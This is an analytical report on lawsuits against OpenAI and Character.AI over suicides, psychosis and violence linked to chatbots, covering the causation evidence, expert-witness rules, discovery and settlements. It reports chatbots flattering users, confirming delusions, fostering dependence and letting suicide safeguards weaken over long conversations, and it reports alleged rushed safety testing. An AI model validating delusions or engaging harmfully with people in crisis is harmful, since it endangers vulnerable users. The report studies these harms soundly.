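OpenAI's own estimates cover the most people. About 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, as cited in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts who turn to chatbots. Another 0.07 per cent, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania, according to *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a June 2026 case report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that 0.15 per cent may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. These figures imply 800 million weekly users, of whom 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people.

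None of these figures measures harm, because people who are already suicidal may open ChatGPT to talk about it, just as sick people go to hospitals. The estimates also depend on how well OpenAI's software recognises a crisis, and writers don't always repeat them accurately. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, reports the figure for suicidal planning or intent as a figure for suicidal ideation, which is much more common.

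The evidence on delusions consists mostly of individual cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), the largest collection, analyses 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, gathered through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 95 came from people who said a chatbot had harmed them and 90 from relatives, friends or partners. Four described suicides. The reports often mentioned intensive use and chatbots that seemed to confirm delusional beliefs. But everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm, and there was no comparison group, so the study can't show how common such harm is or whether the chatbots caused it.

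*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* reviewed 35 studies in July 2026 and linked psychosis, dependency and suicidality to excessive validation by chatbots. The evidence is weaker than 35 studies would normally provide, because they include a 2005 experiment with computer agents and a 2018 study of Wysa, a therapy app, neither of which tested a modern language model.

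Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a plausible mechanism for how chatbots might contribute to psychosis, in which a user's existing vulnerability and heavy use combine with a chatbot's tendency to flatter and to make things up. They call the proposal provisional. In the June case report, the chatbot had agreed with a patient's delusions, but drugs had brought on the psychosis and the chatbot was not the primary cause. The Parallel Consultation concludes that existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

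Researchers have studied loneliness and dependence more systematically. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice on measures including life satisfaction, loneliness and social support. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. Surveying users twice helps to establish whether the companionship or the lower well-being came first, but people whose friendships were already failing may have been more likely to keep using the app.

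A randomised trial avoids that problem. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. This is the best evidence here against a large average effect, but the trial was too small to reliably detect rare effects. If chatbots seriously harmed one user in a thousand, probably none of the roughly 90 people in the chatbot group would have been affected.

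Some studies find benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, found that students who used an AI well-being tool had more positive moods than other students and a faster drop in loneliness over the semester. That tool was built to improve well-being, though, while the families are suing over general chatbots and role-playing characters.

In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 volunteered that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* cites this survey and a study of 12- to 21-year-olds in which 13 per cent had sought mental health advice from chatbots, and more than 92 per cent of those found it helpful. Like the Human Line Project's 185 reports, the 30 students' accounts are people's explanations of their own experience, and nobody knows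 what would have happened without the chatbot. It would be inconsistent to accept one set of accounts as proof and dismiss the other. *CoMPASS* (2026), a paper on a test of how chatbots encourage attachment, cites research on both sides and notes that later authors added important caveats to the Replika result.

It seems quite likely that chatbots can worsen delusions in some vulnerable people, but nobody has measured how often. The evidence that they cause suicides is weaker. Even if ChatGPT lowered the suicide rate among its users, that wouldn't settle the matter in OpenAI's favour. If it prevented 300 suicides a year and caused 100, for example, 100 families could still truthfully say that it had caused a death. The 300 lives saved would matter when a jury weighed the design's benefits against its risks, but they would not disprove causation in the other 100 cases.

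### What would settle general causation?

Researchers can't use an ordinary clinical trial to determine whether a chatbot causes suicide. At a rate of 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, they would expect only one or two deaths in a year among 10,000 participants. It would also be unethical to expose people to a chatbot that the researchers suspected could kill them.

Developers may already have the most useful evidence, because they compare versions of a model by giving them to randomly chosen groups of users. If OpenAI released the records of past comparisons, and an independent body matched them confidentially to death certificates, researchers could see whether more people died after using one version than after using another. With ten million Americans in each group for a year, they would expect about 1,400 suicides per group, and the totals would typically differ by about 50 by chance.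 A version that raised the risk by 10 per cent would add 140 deaths, which should be noticeable, but a 1 per cent increase would add only 14, too few to distinguish from chance. Company tests are probably much smaller and shorter, so researchers might have to combine many of them or also look at hospital admissions for psychosis or mania.

Such a comparison would also fit the legal claims, because the families object to particular features of GPT-4o. Comparing people who use ChatGPT with people who don't is less helpful, since the two groups may differ in many other ways. No developer seems to have released such data.

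Even an excellent study would rarely decide an individual case. If ChatGPT raised the risk of suicide by 5 per cent, about 100 of every 105 users who died by suicide would have died anyway. On those statistics alone, a family that blamed ChatGPT would have less than a one in twenty chance of being right. In 1995 the federal appeals court covering California, applying that state's law, required plaintiffs who relied only on such statistics to show that a product more than doubled the risk. Most chatbot plaintiffs would also need the transcript to help show that the chatbot caused the harm.

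### The test for expert witnesses

Plaintiffs in California can try to prove causation without a perfect study. Under the Sargon test, named after a 2012 ruling by the state's highest court, a judge excludes an expert's opinion if it relies on material that experts can't reasonably use, if the material doesn't support the expert's reasons, or if the opinion is speculative. The judge examines the expert's method and leaves the jury to decide whether the conclusion is right. The Lyons and Gavalas cases are in federal court, where judges apply a similar test called Daubert.

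In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Kuhl explained how a plaintiff can prove causation for a new kind of harm. She relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway*, a 2024 appeal over a railway worker who had died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. An expert calculated that exposure to diesel exhaust at the worker's level would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people, and concluded that it had probably contributed to his illness. The trial judge excluded the opinion because no study linked diesel exhaust to that particular cancer. The appeal court reversed the decision, holding that an expert may draw a reasonable conclusion from related evidence and that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose the chance to have their case heard because the medical literature is incomplete.

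The companies preferred a 2023 appeal about the diabetes drug Onglyza. The plaintiffs' expert concluded from a single trial that the drug's active ingredient caused heart failure. The scientists who ran that trial had warned that the result might be a false positive, and the expert admitted that it could have been chance. He also ignored other studies in humans that found no such link. The court upheld the exclusion of his testimony because he had misapplied six of the nine Bradford Hill factors, a standard checklist for deciding whether a statistical association reflects a cause.

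A psychiatrist who testified against OpenAI based only on the 185 reports would closely resemble the Onglyza expert, particularly if he ignored the trial that found no overall effect. One who set out all the evidence would be closer to Garner. On the Bradford Hill factors, she could cite a plausible mechanism, chat logs in which the chatbot's encouragement came before the delusion, and the link between heavier use and signs of dependence. She would have to concede that dependence might cause the heavier use, that the experiments are small, and that their results are mixed.

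Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) reports that Kuhl allowed 10 of the 11 experts on social media to testify. The companies had objected that the experts failed to separate the effects of an app's features from those of other people's posts. Kuhl found this objection too general to justify excluding them all. Chatbot developers could make a similar argument, but they would have less reason to attribute the content to others, because their own models write the replies.

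When cases are grouped, one ruling on general causation can affect every plaintiff in the group. Before Kuhl ruled, the companies' lawyers had indicated that excluding the experts could end the claims of hundreds of plaintiffs, according to Bloomberg's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users’ Authority to Testify on Distress* (2025). Kuhl suggested that users might be able to establish some harm without experts by describing their own distress.

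A defence lawyer objected at a later hearing that only an expert can identify the medical cause of an injury. In Bloomberg's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025), Kuhl wonders aloud where to draw the line, and whether it should matter if a distressed person had seen a doctor. Schulman may face the same problem with Allan Brooks, who can tell a jury what he believed during his three weeks of talking to ChatGPT but can't give a medical opinion on why he believed it.

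## Which internal documents have come out so far?

Even a jury convinced that ChatGPT contributed to a death would want to know what OpenAI knew and what it decided to do. Families have had to answer mostly without the company's internal files, relying on the victims' chat logs, rules and reports that OpenAI published, press leaks and former employees. Documents or testimony that a court forced a developer to hand over would be far more useful, but there are hardly any. As of early December 2026, no suit by an injured user or a bereaved family seems to have made public any internal emails, test reports or sworn testimony from a chatbot developer's staff. The few orders that have forced OpenAI to release something in these cases concern users' chats.

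### Who has the chats?

The Raines found their son Adam's conversations with ChatGPT by searching his devices after he died. In their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, they argue that OpenAI's part in his death would otherwise have stayed hidden. According to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, OpenAI included its own extracts in its answer to the lawsuit and the full transcripts are under seal, so readers can see only what each side selected. The logs show what ChatGPT told Adam, but nothing about decisions inside OpenAI.

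Other families have less evidence. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her, alleges that OpenAI is withholding his complete chat history. Particle's *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, a short news summary, reports that OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement, and that the news site Ars Technica found no clear policy on what happens to a user's data after death. Adams's estate faces the added problem that the account belonged to her son. A family that can't open an account may never learn whether it has a claim, so the known cases probably overrepresent users whose relatives could get into a phone or laptop.

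### OpenAI's published rules on suicide

According to TIME (2025), the Raines' lawyers said their amended complaint alleges intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference, which could increase the damages. They announced it in a *News Alert* (2025), promising "bombshell evidence" from OpenAI's own policy documents. Those documents were already on OpenAI's website, and the alert links to them there. The most important is the Model Spec, which Futurism describes as a public-facing document about how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

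The Raines compare three versions of the rules:

- Guidelines from July 2022 told ChatGPT to refuse requests for "inappropriate content". The list included self-harm, defined as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it.
- The first Model Spec replaced them on 8 May 2024, five days before OpenAI launched GPT-4o. It told the model to let users in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources. It also said the model "should not change or quit the conversation".
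- A revision of 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died, left self-harm off the list of disallowed content. A separate section on risky situations told the model to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

The Raines claim that the 2022 guidelines banned any discussion of suicide and that OpenAI removed the ban to keep users engaged, but the guidelines' wording is narrower. A teenager who writes that he thinks about death isn't obviously asking for content that promotes self-harm, so the guidelines may never have required ChatGPT to end such a conversation. OpenAI's instructions to the people who trained and rated the model would help settle this, but they are not public.

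The lawyers' alert also goes further than the complaint by describing the February revision as downgrading the ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to take care. In the complaint, the Raines acknowledge that the revised rules still said ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Their better argument is about the instruction never to quit the conversation, which was in both Model Specs and could easily conflict with the ban if a user kept returning to the subject. OpenAI can reply that cutting off someone in a crisis is dangerous too. The Raines cite a group of clinicians who recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT immediately say it isn't human and send the user to a person or a crisis line.

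The dates prove less than the alert implies. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, after the first change, so that change can't explain why his use grew later. The lawyers link the growth to the second change. By their count, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to 300 in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 to 17 per cent. The same pattern might have appeared if his condition was getting worse for other reasons. A new rule also doesn't change a model until OpenAI trains the model to follow it. The company could check whether conversations with many other users changed after 12 February, but the Raines can't. They allege on "information and belief" that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after the May 2024 change.

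OpenAI's published test results give the Raines somewhat firmer evidence. In August 2025 the company released a report on GPT-5, a later model, that included scores for GPT-4o. GPT-4o handled every request for self-harm instructions correctly in tests with a single prompt, but scored 73.5 per cent in conversations with several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. That is plausible, but a report from August 2025 doesn't establish what the company had measured by May 2024. The two scores also come from different tests, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap.

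On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it had learned "over time" that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions". The failure-to-warn claim depends heavily on whether OpenAI learned this before April 2025, but the post gives no date. The Raines treat the post as an admission, although elsewhere in the complaint they call the explanation about long interactions a distraction from the removal of the refusal rule.

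The lawyers also make too much of a remark by Sam Altman. In September 2025 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. That figure need not have come from OpenAI's files. More than 700,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, or around 14,000 a week, so anyone could get roughly the same number by assuming that a tenth of them had used ChatGPT.

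### Leaks about the launch of GPT-4o

The claims about shortened testing come from reporters and former employees. The Raines allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May, and that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour. Citing press reports, they say OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. One unnamed employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. William Saunders, a former research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control much more capable AI, resigned days after the launch and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

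In April 2025, an interviewer asked Altman about such departures. He replied that people have different views on AI safety and pointed to OpenAI's track record.

So many people describe the same hurry that OpenAI probably did rush the testing, but it is much less clear that the rush had anything to do with suicide. The preparedness team, which checks models for catastrophic risks, was one of the teams that found the schedule too tight. That should worry anyone who relies on OpenAI to catch such risks, but giving the team more time might not have revealed how GPT-4o would treat a suicidal teenager over several months. Readers can look up the quotations, but not the schedules, test plans or emails that would show what OpenAI left out of the testing.

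Leaks have been just as important in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The public first learned from the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI staff had discussed calling the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI hadn't alerted the police to the account it had banned. In September and November 2026, the magazine *Mother Jones* described some of her conversations with ChatGPT. The November article cited unnamed sources.

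### What courts have ordered in the chatbot cases

On 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of Van Rootselaar's chats secret, partly because press coverage had already revealed many of them. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she ordered their release on 8 December, except for parts about weapons and explosives. She refused the plaintiffs' request to black out possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the cases.

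OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts when online services may disclose users' messages. Corley answered that neither the police nor the government of British Columbia had asked for secrecy, and that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Other families may be able to use that last point if OpenAI cites the Act when they ask for a dead relative's chats. The chats show what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar, but not what OpenAI's employees said to each other before they decided not to call the police.

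In the stalking case, lawyers for the woman who feared violence from her ex-boyfriend asked for early discovery in *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application* (2026). Within days of her suing, Judge Kahn ordered OpenAI to send them the ex-boyfriend's chats by 17 April, but the public can't see them.

According to Bloomberg Government, the woman in that case says an automated OpenAI system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and shut it down. She alleges that a member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day and decided the suspension was a mistake, although the chats named people he was targeting. OpenAI said it first learned of the situation in April 2026. A record of that review would show which account is right and how a person at OpenAI came to overrule the warning, but Kahn's order, as reported, covers only the chats.

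Discovery has been much slower for the Raines, and most of what is publicly known about it concerns OpenAI's requests to them. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had asked for all documents about memorial events for Adam. The request, which Futurism quotes, included videos, photographs and eulogies, and OpenAI also asked for a list of attendees. Above the Law's *OpenAI Asks Grieving Family for Funeral Guest List, Pictures, Videos* (2025) reports that the family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment". OpenAI may have wanted the guest list to find people who could testify about other causes of Adam's distress, but it's harder to see why the company needed photographs.

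The pause on discovery motions in February 2026 took away the Raines' usual way of forcing OpenAI to answer disputed requests. OpenAI may still have given them internal documents without the public knowing, because the two sides don't normally file what they exchange until they use it in court.

The main items stood like this in early December 2026:

| Item | How it got out | What it shows | Can a reader see it? |
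|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine's chats | Family searched his devices | What ChatGPT wrote to him | Extracts only |
| Guidelines of 2022, Model Specs of 2024 and 2025 | OpenAI published them | How OpenAI wanted its models to behave | Yes |
| GPT-4o's scores in the GPT-5 report | OpenAI published them | More failures in tests with several turns | Yes |
| Blog post of 26 August 2025 | OpenAI published it | OpenAI knew by then that safeguards could weaken | Yes |
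| Accounts of the GPT-4o launch | Press and former staff | Claims of rushed testing | Quotations only |
| Debate about calling the police on Van Rootselaar | Press leak | Staff saw a possible danger | News reports only |
| Van Rootselaar's chats | Press leaks, then a court order | How ChatGPT answered her | Release ordered for 8 December, with parts withheld |
| The alleged stalker's chats | Court order | What he and ChatGPT discussed | No, they go to the plaintiff's lawyers |
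| Soelberg's full chats | Withheld, his mother's estate alleges | Unknown | No |

### What other suits have forced out

Companies and authors have obtained much more material from AI developers than injured users have. News publishers suing OpenAI over copyright in New York first asked for 1.4 billion ChatGPT logs, according to Anderson Kill. OpenAI offered to run searches itself and hand over the results. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang instead ordered it to produce 20 million anonymised logs, excluding deleted chats, temporary chats and those of business customers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI hadn't explained how producing the logs would endanger users' privacy when a protective order already covered them.

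OpenAI objected in a letter, quoted by Willison (2025), that no court lets people suing Google search the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users regardless of relevance. On 2 December 2025, Wang refused to reconsider her order, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026 (Susskind, 2026, *Discoverability of AI Data*). OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls. Stein answered that ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, The National Law Review reports.

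OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the publishers' sample is at most about 0.2 per cent of them. The families in the chatbot lawsuits could still learn a good deal from it, because it runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and so includes conversations from before and after OpenAI changed its suicide rules in May 2024. If one conversation in 10,000 involved suicidal intent, for example, the sample would contain about 2,000 of them, which should be enough to see whether ChatGPT's typical reply had changed. But the protective order keeps the logs confidential for now.

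Families who want strangers' chats would have to persuade a judge that the chats are relevant to their own case. Wang, for example, refused to make the New York Times hand over records of its own use of AI, which she considered irrelevant to the main issue and too expensive to review. The paper would have had to go through more than 80,000 entries, and she estimated that checking them for legally privileged material could cost $1 million or more.

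In November 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to turn over its in-house lawyers' messages about deleting data that came from a pirate library. Bloomberg Law's *In Rare Move, OpenAI Must Share Lawyer Records* (2025) reports that she thought OpenAI had given up attorney-client privilege over the messages and that they could help prove deliberate infringement. OpenAI said it would appeal.

The publishers have also fought over evidence that may no longer exist. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise delete, and days later refused to narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output for their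 articles, Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. The publishers stand to gain from this accusation, but if it's true, families should ask early what OpenAI can search for and what it has deleted, since similar tools might find conversations about suicide.

The Raines have already used material from the copyright case. They cite the transcript of a June 2025 hearing, where OpenAI explained how it trains its models to withhold dangerous answers, to argue that the company knows how to make ChatGPT refuse. They then contrast ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce a copyrighted book with its continued conversations with Adam.

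Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI has exposed more of what its leaders wrote and said in private. Musk claims that they betrayed the charitable purpose for which he gave $38 million. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to a jury in January 2026. Her ruling quotes a private note from November 2017 in which co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if OpenAI became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". Two months before the note, a board member had told Musk that Brockman wanted to keep the non-profit structure. OpenAI called the suit baseless, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Oakland Review of Books' *The billionaires’ duel at the courthouse* (2026) describes the trial that followed in Oakland from inside the courthouse.

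Musk's case has also produced sworn testimony about the OpenAI board's firing of Altman in November 2023, which the Raines could describe only second-hand. They quote later public remarks by Helen Toner, a director at the time, to show that Altman had misled the board before it fired him. In an October 2025 deposition, co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman's lawyers can cross-examine Sutskever about that memo, which they can't do with a quotation from an interview. But neither the memo nor Brockman's note is about how ChatGPT treats vulnerable users.

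Authors suing Meta have also exposed employees' messages about training AI on pirated books. In its *Order re Motion to Seal*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California required Meta to publicly file an exhibit it had wanted to keep secret.

This is partly because the copyright suits and Musk's suit are older than the Raines'. But Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets only in July 2026, and by 13 October it had an order for some company records and for depositions of three individuals and OpenAI itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that the judge found Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken". The plaintiff in the stalking case also got records quickly because she could show an urgent need. Most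 of the families are suing over a death that has already happened, so they have to wait for discovery on the normal schedule unless they can show that evidence is at risk.

### What the families still need

The Raines' allegations indicate which records would matter most to them and to other families:

- Messages about who moved GPT-4o's launch date, who recommended a delay and whether investors applied pressure.
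- The original test plan for GPT-4o, the tests that OpenAI actually ran, and any results from long conversations about suicide.
- Written objections from safety staff and the replies they received.
- Targets for how long or how often people should use ChatGPT, and experiments on how memory, flattery or a human-like manner affected use.
- Drafts and discussions of the rule changes in May 2024 and February 2025, with the instructions OpenAI used to train the model on them.
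- Internal counts of users in a mental health crisis, with the dates on which executives saw them.
- The safety scores OpenAI recorded for each victim's messages, and any sign that an employee looked at them.

The safety scores should be among the easiest records to get, because they concern the victim's own account and OpenAI can't object that they reveal other users' secrets. OpenAI will probably resist more over records of the launch and the rule changes, because its lawyers may have taken part in those discussions. The families would then need a ruling like Wang's, or employees who can testify about what happened without repeating legal advice.

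## What becomes public when a case settles, and when it is tried?

When families obtain OpenAI's launch emails or safety scores in discovery, whether the public sees them depends on the confidentiality orders in the case and how far the case gets. Character.AI and Google settled five cases in January 2026, and their internal files stayed private. But social media companies fought very similar claims for more than four years, and a good deal of their internal research became public.

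### How a document stays secret

Suppose a safety engineer at a chatbot company writes a memo warning that the chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations. A family sues and requests documents on the subject, and the company hands over the memo. The family's lawyers can read it, but the judge will usually have issued a protective order, which keeps documents exchanged in discovery confidential and normally lets the lawyers use them only for that case.

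In federal court, anyone who wants an order keeping documents confidential has to show good cause, for example that the documents contain trade secrets or confidential research. The two sides often agree on the terms because arguing over every document would take months, but the judge doesn't have to accept their agreement. In *Young v. Panera, LLC* (2024), a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, where Megan Garcia sued, turned down a confidentiality agreement that the restaurant chain Panera had asked the court to approve, though Panera was free to try again.

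The US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Joint Motion for Protective Order* (2023), issued in a suit over the asthma drug Singulair, is fairly typical. It lets a company label its own documents "confidential" or, if they are especially sensitive, for "attorneys' eyes only". The stricter label covers research and development that could help a competitor, so the engineer's memo might well qualify. All deposition testimony automatically gets the stricter label until 30 days after the lawyers receive the final transcript. The other side can challenge a label, but that takes time its lawyers could spend on the case. The duty of confidentiality continues after the case ends, and orders like this usually also require the lawyers to return or destroy the documents then.

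A company's insurer may see more than the public does. In the California social media cases, a *Stipulated [Proposed] Protective Order* gave insurers access to confidential documents that they needed to defend a claim or determine whether they had to cover it.

Sealing is a separate step that applies to papers filed with the court, which the public normally has a right to read. If the family's lawyers attach the memo to a filing, the company has to ask the judge to seal it. Federal judges in California require "compelling reasons" to seal papers closely related to the merits of a case, but only good cause to seal papers about a discovery dispute. California's state courts, where most of the ChatGPT cases are, have a similar rule. So the memo could stay secret while the lawyers argue about whether the company must hand over more memos, then become public when the family's lawyers use it to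 show that the case should go to trial.

If the case settles first, the lawyers may never file the memo. A settlement is a private contract, and the company can ask the family to keep the amount secret and stop talking about the case. But under Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990, courts can't enforce an agreement that conceals a "public hazard", which includes a product that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. News organisations can challenge such an agreement. No court appears to have applied the law to a chatbot.

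### How a document gets out

Before trial, documents most often become public when a party files them in support of a motion. Summary judgment matters most because the plaintiffs have to produce their best evidence to survive it. At trial, the memo becomes very hard to keep confidential once a witness has read it aloud in open court. The Singulair order left the use of documents at trial to a later agreement or ruling.

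Journalists can also ask a judge to release documents. In the American opioid litigation, the owner of a West Virginia newspaper and the *Washington Post* sought a federal database of painkiller shipments, which the government had given to the cities and counties suing the drug companies under a protective order. The trial judge refused. An appeals court ruled for the newspapers in 2019, and within weeks the *Post* published an analysis of 76 billion pills. The newspapers made the data public, not the cities and counties, which could already use it in their cases.

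Some plaintiffs' lawyers ask for a clause that lets them share documents between cases. This saves the next family from starting again, though it doesn't inform the public. The Singulair lawyers had a strong practical argument for such a clause. The same two lawyers led 356 of the 357 cases, which were spread across 13 judges, and without the clause they would have to keep requesting documents they had already read.

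The judge refused anyway. She relied on Foltz v. State Farm, a 2003 decision of the federal appeals court covering California. Under Foltz, people in a separate case first have to show that the documents are relevant to it. The court that issued the protective order then decides whether to change it, and the court hearing the separate case decides whether they are entitled to the documents. The appeals court strongly favours sharing, but it doesn't want lawyers to get around limits that another judge has set. That concern is sensible when the cases differ, but it seems less pressing when hundreds of people say the same drug affected their minds.

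The coordinated ChatGPT cases mostly avoid this problem, since Judge Schulman can issue one protective order for all of them. The federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death is outside the group, so his estate may need permission to use what the other families find.

### The Character.AI settlements

On 6 January 2026 the two sides in a Texas case against Character.AI asked the judge to pause it. They had reached a settlement that would probably resolve similar cases everywhere, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026). The next day a filing in *Garcia* disclosed an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas.

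The filings described a "mediated settlement in principle", according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). This means a neutral mediator had helped the sides negotiate, but they still had to complete the agreement. Conway dismissed Garcia's case the same day. The parties had 90 days to finalise the deal or show good reason to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

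The companies did not disclose the terms, so the public doesn't know how much the families received, how much of it Google paid, or whether the families promised not to discuss what they had learned. It is also unclear whether the deal covers every family, because the organisations behind Garcia counted six federal cases against Character.AI in November 2025, one more than the number reported settled.

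A dispute over legal fees could still reveal the size of Garcia's settlement. Calculating a percentage fee requires knowing the total, although a judge can review the figure privately. In February 2026 an Orlando law firm asked the court for a share of the fees from the settlement and complained that it had been "left in the dark" about the deal, Law360 reports. A former attorney called the firm's claims baseless, and the judge ordered the firm to produce documents to support them. The settlement was still pending as of 24 February.

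Garcia had sued less than fifteen months earlier. Her case made public her complaint and Conway's ruling that the app could count as a product, but none of the internal reports that she alleged had shown Google the dangers of its LaMDA model. Google presumably still has those reports, and the settlement doesn't prevent Joel Gavalas from asking for them in his own suit over Gemini. He would have to convince a different judge that reports about an older model matter to his case, and he would probably have to accept a new protective order.

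### Why a company pays to avoid a verdict

A company may pay far more to settle a claim than the claim seems to be worth if many similar claims are waiting. Suppose a chatbot developer has a 40 per cent chance of losing $10 million at trial and faces 200 other pending claims. The trial alone has an expected cost of $4 million.

But the other 200 plaintiffs are watching. If the company loses, they will ask for more, because a jury has now accepted the theory and the trial has made the company's documents public. Say a loss adds $0.5 million to the cost of each claim, or $100 million altogether, while a win takes $0.2 million off each, or $40 million altogether. In millions of dollars, the expected cost of going to trial is then:

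(0.4 × 10) + (0.4 × 100) − (0.6 × 40) = 4 + 40 − 24 = 20

Even before counting legal fees, the company should be willing to pay up to $20 million to avoid the trial, five times what the claim is worth by itself. The family can expect only $4 million from a trial, so any payment between those two figures leaves both sides better off. Part of the payment is for keeping the amount confidential, because if the other 200 families learned that the company had paid $20 million, they would want the same.

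The result depends heavily on the odds of losing. If they are 20 per cent, the sum becomes 2 + 20 − 32, and the company should expect to come out $10 million ahead by going to trial. The break-even point in this example is about 27 per cent. A company that reasons this way will settle with the families whose evidence is strongest and take the weaker cases to a jury, so the public verdicts will make the claims as a whole look weaker than they are. A judge can reduce this effect by choosing representative cases for bellwether trials, but the company can still settle any of those cases just before trial.

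Families can refuse a settlement, and their lawyers must follow that decision. But if a parent turns down $15 million to get a public trial, most of the benefit goes to strangers.

It's hard to say how far this explains the Character.AI settlements. With five other claims instead of 200, the same assumptions give an expected cost of $4.4 million, barely above the value of the claim. For this explanation to hold, the companies would need to have expected many more lawsuits than that. They may also have wanted to spare their executives from testifying, or thought they would lose.

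### From the first social media suits to Section 230

Social media companies had the same incentives, but they faced so many plaintiffs for so long that settling quietly with each one was unlikely to end the litigation. In January 2022, Matthew Bergman's Social Media Victims Law Center filed one of the first suits, against Meta and Snap, over the suicide of an 11-year-old girl in Connecticut. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had leaked the company's internal research on teenagers the previous autumn.

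Duffy notes that Bergman later also represented Garcia. Defence lawyers overlap too, since Law360 lists Covington & Burling, which defended Meta in its August 2026 trial, among the firms in the Garcia case.

The federal cases went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland on 6 October 2022, according to *Case Management Order No. 1* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2023, the court's *Case Management Order No. 5* put strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn among the claims she would consider first. The families suing OpenAI now lead with the same two theories.

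Section 230 was a serious obstacle for the social media plaintiffs because other users had written most of what the children saw. In November 2023 Gonzalez Rogers held that the law barred claims over endless feeds and the lack of night-time blocks and default time limits, because changing these would affect how a platform publishes other people's posts. She let the plaintiffs proceed with claims about weak parental controls, poor age checks, accounts that are hard to delete, and failure to warn of known dangers.

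In the parallel California cases, Judge Carolyn Kuhl had dismissed the strict liability claims a month earlier but let the negligence claims proceed, so plaintiffs there could go to trial without establishing that Instagram is a product.

### Meta's buried study

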